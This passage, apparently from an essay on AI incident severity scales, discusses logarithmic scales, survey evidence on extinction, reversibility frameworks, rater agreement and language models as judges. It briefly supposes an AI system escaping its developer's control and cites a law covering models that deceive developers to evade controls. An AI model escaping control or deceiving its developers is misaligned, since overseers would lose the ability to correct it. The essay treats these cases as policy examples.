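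The top level also includes "authoritarian lock-in", the permanent regime that Saeri and colleagues suggest might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Even the higher figure may be too low. Spread over the world's 8 billion people, a million deaths is 1/8,000 of a death per person, or about a third of a broken leg. A hundred million is 1/80 (0.0125) of a death per person, which is less than the weight of 0.02 that an earlier example gave to a wrongful arrest with one night in jail.

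That weight was invented, a lock-in might affect only some countries, and many people already live under authoritarian regimes and would lose less. Even so, anyone who accepts both numbers must believe that a lifetime without political freedom is on average less harmful than one night in a cell.

### Tenfold steps

Engineers often handle such wide ranges with a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Each step in the table is a tenfold increase in deaths.

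| Deaths | Delphi level | Tenfold steps above one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 million | 5 | 7 |
| 6.4 billion (80% of humanity) | 5 | 9.8 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 5 | 9.9 |

If each step on the scale is a tenfold increase in deaths, ten steps cover everything from a single death to human extinction. Doubling the death toll moves an incident by only 0.3 of a step, so the scale can be used with rough estimates. This is useful in the first days after a disaster, when nobody has a reliable count.

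However, the scores can't be added. Two incidents that each kill 1,000 people kill 2,000 together, which scores 3.3, not 6. Averaging them is even more misleading. With an even chance of one death or of everyone dying, the average score is about 5, which corresponds to roughly 90,000 deaths, but the average number of deaths is 4 billion. Large differences also look small near the top of the scale. The last two rows of the table differ by 1.6 billion deaths but only 0.1 of a step, the same as the difference between four and five deaths.

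A logarithmic scale can still have a ceiling. Chernobyl and Fukushima both have the top rating of 7 on the international nuclear event scale, although Fukushima released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material. In 2011 the geophysicist David Smythe proposed an open-ended alternative, similar to the magnitude scale for earthquakes. Removing the ceiling would distinguish between such events, but adding or averaging the scores would still cause problems. A database that publishes logarithmic scores should therefore also store the underlying counts.

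### Whether judgments follow the numbers

A larger scale helps little if the people who supply the weights don't respond to larger numbers. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. One explanation is that people picture a single bird covered in oil and put a price on that image.

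In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20% among those who considered only extinction, and 9.5% among those who first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million.

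Comparing extinction with the loss of a city evidently made people give more weight to the number of deaths, but not nearly in proportion to it. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city. If priorities followed expected deaths, even someone who would make protecting the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain should make preventing extinction the top priority at a risk of 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01%.

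Thinking about the city also had no detectable effect on how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and other goals, such as healthcare. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Most did well on the practice questions, but their median threshold for extinction was 20%, compared with 22% for people without the training.

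These answers aren't necessarily irrational. Someone might doubt that governments can do much about extinction, or believe that they owe more to people who are suffering now. But a researcher couldn't use the answers to work out how much worse extinction is than the loss of a city.

The answers also depended on whether people considered extinction by itself or alongside other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked about it by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. Another sample ranked it among eight issues and, on average, placed it behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

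Extinction would also make a poor anchor for the top of a scale. Death works as an anchor because nearly everyone considers it a grave harm, but only 69% of the Americans in one of the surveys said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Another 25% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 6.5% said it would be good. Results in China were similar.

### A thousand deaths at once

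Even if everyone responded to the number of deaths, they might disagree about whether one disaster that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate accidents that kill one person each. Some analysts have proposed measuring the social cost of an accident with N deaths as N raised to some power. If the power is 1, deaths add up. If it is 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

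The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no formula based only on the number of deaths is justified, because the social impact of an accident depends heavily on what people infer from it about future risks. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it convinced many people that worse accidents were likely and cost the industry dearly.

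The chance of something worse is a good reason not to judge accidents by their death toll alone when deciding how to respond. It does not raise their severity, because severity does not include that chance. If an AI system escaped its developer's control for an hour and harmed nobody, the incident's severity would be zero, but it might deserve more attention than a fatal crash.

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for many small accidents over one large one with the same expected deaths. In 2017 the economists Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed studies of people's attitudes to such risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. They also explained that catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness. Suppose a danger will kill, on average, one person in a group of 100. If everyone has an independent 1% risk, there is about a 26% chance that two or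 more people will die. If one named person is certain to die and the rest are safe, that chance is zero. Anyone who wants above all to avoid multiple deaths should therefore prefer the second case, even though one person bears all the risk.

Deaths that happen together can do more harm than the same number scattered across a country. If a disaster kills half the people in a town of 2,000, the survivors may lose their school, their employers and most of the people who would have comforted them. A rater can count these losses as harms to the survivors. Raising the number of deaths to a power instead would add the same amount whether or not survivors were affected this way.

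### The last survivors

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the opposite, because survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would end a civilisation that might have lasted far longer than it already has.

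*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. They only had to compare two differences, which avoids the impossible numbers that a trade-off or a gamble would need. The table shows how many thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

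| Version of the question | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants have a long and very happy future | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit predicted, most people do not at first judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the future unless something draws their attention to it. Some participants were reminded to "please remember to consider" the long term, and some of them may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. Of 28 people committed to reducing extinction risk, 24 agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad without any reminder.

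A scale that adds up deaths gives the same answer as the majority. The first step, in which 80% of people die, adds 6.4 billion deaths. The second, in which the remaining 20% die, adds 1.6 billion, so the first step is four times as large. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that at least 10 million billion people could live in the future. If the scale also counted each of those lives as a loss, the second step would be more than a million times as large as the first.

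The severity of human extinction depends on whether we count the people who would never be born because of it. Severity weights measure harm to a person, and many philosophers deny that someone can be harmed by never being born. Americans seem undecided on a related question. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether an additional happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Extinction could therefore count as 8 billion deaths or vastly more, and better survey methods wouldn't settle which is right.

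### Harms that close off choices

Parfit judged a war that kills everyone to be much worse than one that kills 99% of people, partly because people could recover from the second. Whether a harm is permanent is a separate matter from how large it is. A week-long blackout across a continent might do more immediate damage than a coup in a small country, but people can still decide how to prevent another blackout, while a coup may take away their power to reverse it.

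Gomez and colleagues recount how the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why keeping such decisions open has a value of its own. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the internal parameters needed to run it. The model would help doctors but might also help people make weapons. Nobody can withdraw the weights once others have copied them. The model has an even chance of being dangerous, and tests over the next year will show whether it is. The table shows the net number of deaths prevented.

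| | Publish now | Wait for the tests, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 0 |
| Later years, if the model is safe | 50 | 50 |
| Later years, if it is dangerous | −40 | 0 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

Waiting is better than publishing now by 10, even though the model would have prevented 10 deaths in the first year. Without the tests, waiting would be worth only 5, because the developer would still have to publish without knowing whether the model was safe. The difference of 20 between waiting with the tests and waiting without them is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. It is the value of being able to act on new information, which the developer would lose by publishing now.

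Publishing now can sometimes be the better choice. If the chance of danger were 10% instead of 50%, publishing now would prevent 51 deaths on average and waiting would prevent 45. Waiting also does irreversible harm, because patients die during the first year.

A severity scale usually needs no separate adjustment for the permanence of a harm to one person. Judges who read that someone will never walk again already take the permanence into account, so adding weight for irreversibility would count it twice. Similarly, death's weight of 1 already includes the loss of everything the person might have gone on to do.

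A coup that permanently ends elections differs from other harms because it also removes the means of correcting them. If the new rulers adopt a disastrous farming policy ten years later, nobody can vote them out. The people who go hungry may have been children at the time of the coup, or not yet born, so they wouldn't appear in any description of its victims. The severity of the coup also depends on later mistakes that nobody can predict, unlike the severity of a long prison sentence or a lasting injury.

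### Four layers of reversibility

Existing AI laws barely address permanence. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's AI Act mentions it only for disruption of critical infrastructure, and California's SB 53 doesn't mention it explicitly. Their escalation framework, which they tested on ten incidents, divides the question of permanence into four layers.

| Layer | Question | Time needed to find out |
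|---|---|---|
| Containment | Can anyone stop the process that is causing harm? | Hours |
| Control | Can whoever is responsible direct, modify or shut down the system again? | Days to weeks |
| Technical state | Can anyone recover the earlier model, data and systems? | Weeks to months |
| Society | Can trust, markets and democratic processes recover? | Possibly years |

Gomez and colleagues apply the layers to Pravda, a Russian network of more than 280 websites that plants disinformation to get it into AI training data. Developers can block some of the sites, but new ones appear. No single organisation controls all the affected models, and removing the material would mean retraining models across the industry. Nobody has a clear way to restore public trust in chatbots' answers.

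For each layer, raters estimate D, the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 to 1. Because the true figure is rarely known at first, decisions use the worst value that fits the early evidence. Gomez and colleagues justify this worst-case rule by the value of keeping options open. But in the example of the model's weights, whether to wait depended on how likely the danger was, which the rule ignores. The rule makes most sense when responding to a false alarm would do little harm, as with a phone call to another government, and much less when the response would be to shut down a hospital's computers.

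D also doesn't measure how important the loss is. Permanently deleting a collection of holiday photos gives a D of 1. Gomez and colleagues provide a formula that multiplies D by the number of people or organisations affected and the cost to each, then adds the cost of recovery, but they offer it as background and not for making the first decision. If someone lost their benefits for six months and then got all the money back, a rater might put D at almost 0, and the months of skipped meals would barely count. Another rater might say that nobody can undo a missed meal, but by that reasoning all past suffering is irreversible, and D would no longer distinguish one harm from another.

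Under one of the framework's rules, if the responsible party can't regain control of a system, D is 1 for the technical and social layers as well. Suppose someone steals a model and never uses it. The developer can't get the copy back, so under the rule, the damage to society would count as completely irreversible even though there hasn't been any.

The framework also allows for partial recovery. Environmental regulators sometimes accept an industrial site that has been cleaned up enough for a new factory, instead of requiring the original meadow to be restored. Governments could likewise agree on an acceptable condition for a damaged system and count only the harm that would remain once it reached that condition. Gomez and colleagues warn that what one country finds acceptable may still harm its neighbours, and that repairs a rich country considers affordable may be too expensive for a poor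 one.

### Acting before harm is confirmed

The framework's triggers for immediate escalation include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a developer's loss of control over a system. Loss of control applies as soon as the developer can't confirm that it can intervene in the system, correct it or shut it down. Another trigger is the theft of a model's weights, if the model could greatly help people do harm and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.

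These triggers exist partly because a developer may be able to see that someone has copied its model, but can't see what the thief does with it. Under SB 53, most critical safety incidents require some harm to have occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that emergency planners have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

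The trigger for lost control needs narrower wording. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't shut down the copies other people run. Read literally, the trigger would therefore apply to every such model from the day of its release, including small models with very limited capabilities. The theft trigger applies only if the model could greatly help people do harm. Adding that condition here would avoid most of these false alarms.

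These triggers call for action because of the harm that might follow, and they don't measure severity. A stolen model that has hurt nobody, for example, would correctly score zero on a scale of harm.

### An open top, a separate field or a separate rule

The simplest change to a severity scale is to leave the top open-ended. A database could record the estimated number of deaths, with a range, instead of stopping at "more than 1 million deaths". Raters could then distinguish 2 million deaths from 2 billion and add deaths across incidents. But one enormous incident would dominate any total that included it. If a disaster killed a million people, a 10% error in the estimate would change the total as much as 100,000 crashes that each killed one person. It would be sensible to publish yearly totals both with and without such incidents.

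Extending the top of the scale doesn't help with a coup that kills nobody, so the database needs a separate field for what a society can no longer do or undo, such as remove its government or take back a published model. The field would be blank for Trudy Perez, even though her injury may be lifelong, because the injury's weight already covers its permanence. The field wouldn't establish how many deaths a lost democracy is equivalent to, but it would at least keep readers from mistaking an incident with few deaths for a minor one.

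A rule can exclude some cases from the scale so that they don't need a severity score. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) supports "red lines" for AI uses and behaviours that it considers unacceptable everywhere because they pose "large-scale, irreversible societal harms". Such a rule is suited to deciding what to prohibit, but it can't be used to compare the damage from two violations. Someone also still has to decide how large and how permanent a harm must be to qualify.

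The strictest version would give catastrophe absolute priority, comparing policies on other effects only if they tied on the risk of catastrophe. Coleman and colleagues mention a principle of this kind as an alternative to multiplying probabilities by outcomes. Taken literally, such a principle would rank a policy that cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion above one that was certain to save a million lives. On average, the first policy would save less than a hundredth of one life among the people now alive.

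A guaranteed response, like the one suggested earlier for wrongful arrests, doesn't have this consequence. An agency could send a specialist team within a day whenever someone steals a dangerous model and still record the harm as zero until the thief does something with it.

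## Testing whether the scale ranks incidents consistently

Whichever design an agency chooses, it needs to know whether the scale would rank the same incidents in the same order if other people rated them. Other changes can also alter the order. The table lists four comparisons, with a test for each. The weights in the third row are the invented ones from the earlier examples.

| Comparison | Test | Example of a failure |
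|---|---|---|
| Between raters | Two people rate the same incidents without conferring | One gives Robert Dillon's arrest a 1 for rights and the other gives it a 3 |
| Over time | The same people answer the same questions some weeks later | Someone who called the arrest worse than the broken leg now says the opposite |
| Between methods | Researchers rank the same incidents with weights from two methods | Thirty psychotic episodes outrank one death at the person trade-off weight of 0.05, but not at the standard gamble weight of 0.02 |
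| Alone and side by side | Some people judge a harm by itself and others judge it next to a different kind of harm | The arrest seems worse than the fracture when people judge each alone, and milder when they compare the two |

Research on other harms is only partly encouraging. Disability weights from different countries correlated highly, and people in several countries agreed on how to rank crimes by severity, but none of the 39 students who took the multiplication test passed it. The evidence on AI incidents so far is mostly about agreement between raters.

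### Two reviewers and ten incidents

In a pilot study published in June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to read the reports on ten incidents. Each reviewer separately rated the severity of ten types of harm for every incident, which produced 100 pairs of ratings. Agreement between the reviewers, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31.

Weighted kappa compares how far apart two raters' ratings are with how far apart they would be by chance. In the invented example below, two raters each give 100 ratings on a three-level scale.

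| | Second rater: 1 | Second rater: 2 | Second rater: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: 1** | 80 | 5 | 3 |
| **First rater: 2** | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **First rater: 3** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The version that MIT used squares the distance between the ratings, so a disagreement of one level costs 1 point and a disagreement of two levels costs 4. Here 12 pairs of ratings differ by one level and 5 differ by two, for a total of 12 + (5 × 4) = 32. If each rater had given the same number of 1s, 2s and 3s as in the table but assigned them at random, the expected total would be about 46. The formula is

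weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

which gives 1 − 32/46 = 0.31, the same as in the pilot.

These two raters chose the same level 83 times out of 100, but they would have matched about 77 times by chance because both gave a 1 to nearly everything. Most real incidents cause only a few of the ten types of harm, so the MIT reviewers may also have agreed mainly about which harms were absent.

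For the same reason, the differences of one or two levels that Mylius found in about 20% of incidents in 2025 could occur with either a high or a low kappa. Ratings for a few incidents differed much more, and Mylius traced some of those disagreements to sparse or inconsistent news reports.

### Why matching the reviewers proves little

The MIT pilot also tested eight language models on the same incidents. Several models' agreement with the human raters on severity met or exceeded the human figure of 0.31, with Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeding it by the most. The researchers ran each model three times to see how often it repeated its own ratings. Across the pilot's five classification tasks, including severity, this self-consistency ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6.

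The MIT reviewers' kappa of 0.31, which a common convention calls only "fair", is a low standard to compare a model against. When a model disagrees with one of those reviewers, it is unclear whether the model or the reviewer is wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had much closer agreement among its nine human raters, who scored 300 AI-generated responses with an average correlation of 0.967 between two raters. A model that departs from ratings this consistent is probably wrong.

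The comparison also favoured the models. The two reviewers rated the incidents separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus. MIT compared the models with that consensus but compared the reviewers with each other. If any two reviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.31 and their errors were independent, a third reviewer of the same quality would have a correlation of about 0.38 with the average of the first two, and would seem better than either of them.

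*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes this mismatch and how to correct it by leaving out each human in turn and comparing both that person and the model with the remaining humans. Correcting the mismatch can change the conclusion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models seemed to agree with people about the quality of answers more closely than people agreed with each other. But the average correlation between one model and one person was 0.418, lower than the 0.474 between two people.

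*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes a fairer comparison for AI incidents by measuring a model's agreement with each human separately. The model and the humans decided whether an incident matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles or about chatbots. Average kappa between humans was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots, and between the model and a human it was 0.69 and 0.81. These results are encouraging, but the study had only three or four human raters per topic, and it tested sorting incidents, not judging their severity.

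Perfect agreement between reviewers would not show that a severity scale is valid. If a scale based severity on how many thousands of people were wronged, both MIT reviewers could follow it and rate one person's six months of wrongful imprisonment as a 1. Their kappa would be 1, but the rating would be absurdly low. Kappa also compares the two reviewers' privacy ratings only with each other, so it can't show whether a privacy harm rated 3 is as bad as a physical harm rated 3.

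### Judging a case alone or beside another kind

Raters may agree because they all compare a case with others of its own kind. Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, although the cabin is far bigger, because they compare the eagle with birds and the cabin with buildings. Sunstein and colleagues call this category-bound thinking, and tested whether it affects legal punishments. They gave each of 1,035 jury-eligible people from Travis County, Texas, one of three pairs of cases.

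| Physical injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|
| A childproof safety cap fails and a child needs hospital care | A company sells repainted cars as new |
| A surgeon ignores safety rules and injures a patient | A distributor breaks a contract and damages a supplier's business |
| Defective steering injures a driver | A trustee manipulates a trust to enrich a favoured client |

Every defendant was a large company that already had to pay $500,000 in compensation. Participants decided how much additional money it should pay as punishment. They judged one case by itself, then read the other, said which company deserved more punishment, and judged the second case. One third of them used a scale from 0 to 8 instead of dollars.

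The median award for a physical injury, averaged over the three cases, was $1 million when people judged the injury alone and $2.25 million when they had just read about a financial loss. Awards for financial losses did not change significantly. Ratings from 0 to 8 showed the same pattern, as did donations to public causes. People offered more to prevent harm to humans, such as skin cancer in farm workers, after reading about a threat to wildlife or coral reefs.

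The order of two cases can reverse depending on whether people judge them separately or together. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, report an experiment in which 114 people set punishments for a business fraud, for a faulty safety cap that led to a child's serious injury, or for both.

| Median award | Child's injury | Business fraud |
|---|---|---|
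| Each case judged alone | $2 million | $5 million |
| Both cases judged together | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

The fraud victim had already received $10 million in compensation and the child only $500,000. Some people who saw only the fraud case may have used the $10 million as a starting point. That can't explain the Texas results, because the compensation there was the same in every case.

### How shared judgments become erratic awards

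People may agree about which cases are worse and still award very different sums. Sunstein and colleagues call this the translation problem. Suppose one juror awards $1 million in a mild case and $5 million in a grave one, while another awards $10 million and $50 million. Both think the grave case deserves five times the punishment, but the second juror's award for the mild case is twice the first juror's award for the grave one.

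Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 899 adults judged 28 cases of injury from faulty products. One group rated how outrageous the company's conduct was, another rated how severely to punish it, and a third named an award in dollars. On average, the three groups ranked the cases similarly, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.92. The table shows how much of the variation in individual answers came from differences between the cases, rather than from differences between people or random noise.

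| Answer | Variation due to the case |
|---|---|
| Punishment rating | 49% |
| Outrage rating | 29% |
| Award in dollars | 6% |
| Logarithm of the award | 42% |

Taking logarithms helps because it turns a juror's habit of naming sums ten times larger than other jurors do into a fixed difference, which no longer hides the differences between cases. Grouping people helped less. When the researchers simulated juries of 12, two juries' rankings of the cases by dollar award had an average correlation of only 0.42.

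This problem should affect severity weights less than dollar amounts, because everyone's scale is anchored to a death that weighs 1. It still occurs, as the huge range of person trade-off answers about paraplegia showed, so researchers should average the logarithms of such answers or report the median.

Neither of these studies measured severity directly. Sunstein and colleagues describe an award as the product of how outrageous the conduct was, how severe the harm was, and the juror's own rate for converting a wish to punish into dollars. Awards could therefore change because blame changed. Donations are an even less direct measure of severity, because they also depend on whether people think the money will help.

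There is still reason to expect the same effect in severity ratings, because raters can interpret words like "severe" relative to harms of the same kind. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that people who read about a boy badly burned at home would readily call the harm "very severe" because they would compare it with other household injuries, not with ruined reputations. Similarly, someone rating Dillon's night in jail as "minor" or "severe" may be comparing it with other wrongful arrests, not with Trudy Perez's spinal injury.

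### Which judgment deserves trust

Side-by-side judgments seem the better basis for a common scale, because an official who has to choose between Dillon and Perez has to compare them. Sunstein and colleagues believe that most people would also have more confidence in a judgment they made while considering a wider range of cases.

But a direct comparison can distort judgments too, because it draws attention to the difference in kind and people may then neglect the difference in degree. A judge comparing a wrongful arrest with a broken leg might think that bodies matter more than procedures and hardly notice whether the person spent one night in jail or six months. Whoever picks the comparison can also influence the answer. Sunstein and colleagues reject showing juries a few cases of other kinds partly because a well-chosen set could push an award up or down. Kahneman and colleagues favour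 broad comparisons only if someone selects them impartially.

People may also have no settled view for either method to measure. A survey could check this by randomly splitting the judges into two halves, then showing the arrest mostly beside physical injuries to one half and mostly beside other rights violations to the other. If the arrest's position relative to a fixed set of harms is the same in both halves, the side-by-side judgments deserve some trust. If its position differs a lot, the judgments depend on which harms the questionnaire shows beside it, and a larger sample would only measure that effect more precisely.

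### When a small change in a weight reverses the ranking

In the earlier example, an app that produced deepfakes of 300 people outranked a fatal car crash by 3 death-equivalents to 1, because each deepfake was given a weight of 0.01. At a weight of 0.002, the app's total is 0.6, and the crash ranks first. The order changes at a weight of 1/300, or about 0.0033.

A fivefold range is plausible for a harm this mild, since published disability weights for similar conditions often differ by a factor of two or more. A ranking that puts the app first and the crash second would hide this uncertainty. Publishing the break-even weight of 0.0033 would let readers with their own view of deepfakes see which incident they should rank higher.

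For a long list of incidents, a computer can repeat the ranking thousands of times, drawing each weight at random from its plausible range each time. The agency can then publish the range of positions each incident occupied and, for any two incidents, how often each ranked higher. If every weight from 0.002 to 0.01 is equally likely, the deepfakes outrank the death in 83% of draws. If equal proportional ranges are equally likely, so that the weight is as likely to fall between 0.002 and 0.004 as between 0.004 and 0.008, the deepfakes outrank the death in 68%. Neither assumption is clearly right, so the agency should state which one it used.

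Each draw should use a single weight for all the deepfakes in the database. If the computer drew a new weight for each incident, it would sometimes rank 200 deepfakes above 300 similar ones, which can't happen under any single weight. The number of victims is also often uncertain, and the computer can vary it separately for each incident.

Some rankings would stay the same throughout the range. An incident with 50 deepfakes, for instance, always ranks below the death, at 0.5 death-equivalents or less. The agency could decide in advance to leave two incidents unranked unless one ranks higher in, say, 90% of draws.

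### A study for AI incidents

A study that runs all four tests would have far fewer respondents than the disability surveys, which had about 30,000. The design below would use 60 harm descriptions, 20 each for physical, psychological and rights-based harms.

| Part | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Main survey | 2,000 members of the public | Say which of two harms was worse for the person, 15 times |
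| Repeat survey | 300 of the same people, a month later | Answer the same questions |
| Single ratings | 600 other people | Rate one harm each, without seeing any others |
| Trade-offs | 300 people, with an interviewer or computer to guide them | Say how many cases of a harm would together be as bad as one death |
| Second panel | 1,000 people in another country | Repeat the main survey |

About two-thirds of the comparisons in the main survey should pair harms of different kinds, since existing scales lack those judgments. Vei and colleagues expect annotators to agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss but to disagree about how much worse. The survey would show whether this expectation is right, and whether people agree even on the order when it is less obvious which harm is worse.

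Each person's 15 questions could include 11 for estimating the scale, one repeated question, and three from a set of 30 pairs that the researchers hold out when they fit the model. The 11 estimation questions would yield 22,000 comparisons, or about 730 per harm. Each held-out pair would get 200 votes, enough to measure the split to within about 7 percentage points. If the scale predicts that 70% of people will call the arrest worse than the broken leg and only 45% do, the scale has failed for that pair. If it predicts accurately for pairs of injuries but poorly for pairs of an injury and an arrest, that would suggest that people use a separate scale for each kind of harm rather than a common one.

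Some of the repeated questions should describe the same facts in different words. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyzed these ratings for three pairs of equivalent requests and found that 16.7% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points when the wording changed. The rewording may have changed what some raters thought the request was for, but shifts that large are unacceptable in a severity scale whatever their cause.

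The trade-offs would show how harms on the scale compare with death. About ten harms would be enough if they range from mild to nearly as bad as death. Interviewers should ask for some exchange rates both directly and through an intermediate harm, and should record any refusals and the reasons given. Researchers can then check the main survey's ranking of the ten harms against the ranking in these answers.

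A second panel matters because two panels can each be reliable and still disagree. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one language model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, although the average ratings of both groups were reliable. If two panels of the public differed that much about rights violations, the researchers would have to publish two scales.

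Finally, the researchers should use the weights to rank about 50 real incidents and ask another group to compare some of those incidents directly. This would test both the weights and the way they are added up. A failure would be easier to recognise if the researchers said beforehand how many pairs of incidents could change order before they considered the ranking unreliable.

### Language models as judges

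Language models could judge all 1,770 pairs of the 60 harms in both orders, which would be slow and expensive with human judges. The most relevant evidence that their answers would be useful comes from *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Models from several companies compared test questions four at a time and chose the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. Twenty-five graduate students did the same for 1,500 of the questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71.

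Lei and colleagues also checked that this agreement went beyond obvious differences between topics, such as medical mistakes being worse than trivia mistakes. They shuffled the models' scores at random within each of 38 groups of questions. None of the 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one. A severity study could run the same test within each kind of harm.

The numbers from *UtilityBench* would not work as severity weights, though. Lei and colleagues treated odds as ratios of harm, so a mistake that the fitted model gives an 80% chance of seeming worse than another counts as four times as harmful. The judges' answers don't support that conversion, and the scale's unit is also an assumption. Harm comparisons made by models would still have to be anchored to human trade-offs.

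A model may also choose an option by its position, regardless of content. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) describes a dilemma in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20, then did so again after the options were swapped. Averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split, which in a severity survey would look as if the two harms were equally bad. Won and colleagues found this behaviour in 61% of dilemmas when they used Opus through a subscription tool and in 22% when they let it reason first. Researchers should therefore report how often a model chooses the same letter in both orders, separately from how often it rates two harms as close in severity.

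Inconsistent answers about close pairs have little effect on a ranking's accuracy. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six small models compared pairs of school texts and pairs of pupils' essays. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the school-text pairs, yet its ranking matched the human one about as well as the ranking from a model that did so for 78%. Consistency on pairs that humans ranked far apart was a much better guide to accuracy. For harms, inconsistency about whether the deepfake or the arrest is worse is less worrying than sometimes rating a broken leg as worse than complete paralysis.

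A panel of three models may agree because they all make the same mistake. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two models scoring answers to riddles agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the models shared about two-thirds of their errors. Models can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a model credit for spotting the worse of two conversations only if it also identified the flaw. Researchers could adapt this test by adding one fact, such as lasting panic attacks, to a harm description and asking the model which detail made that version worse.

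The instructions given to the ranking models need as much care as the choice of model. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three models to rank extracts from Swiss court rulings by severity, and discarded any verdict that changed when the extracts were presented in a different order. Its instructions gave the most weight to explicit and graphic detail, which suited a study of why models refuse to handle such texts. Under those instructions, a wrongful arrest would rank below almost any bloody injury.

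Rights-based harms may need the closest checking. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that models accept limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Models might therefore underrate six months without benefits relative to a night in jail. The models also accepted limits more readily when questioned in Chinese or Hindi than in English or Spanish, so the ranking could depend on the language of the harm descriptions.

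More comparisons by the same models would not remove such a bias, because a model that undervalues benefits gives the same answers as one that correctly judges their loss to be mild. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) recommends checking each suspected bias against a few trusted human answers. *DIAL* (2026) combines many model comparisons with a small number of human ones and carries the uncertainty from both into the final estimates. In a severity study, the human votes on the held-out pairs could provide this check. If people ranked the loss of benefits as worse than the arrest and the models consistently ranked the arrest as worse, the researchers could keep using the models to compare injuries and have people judge the rights violations.
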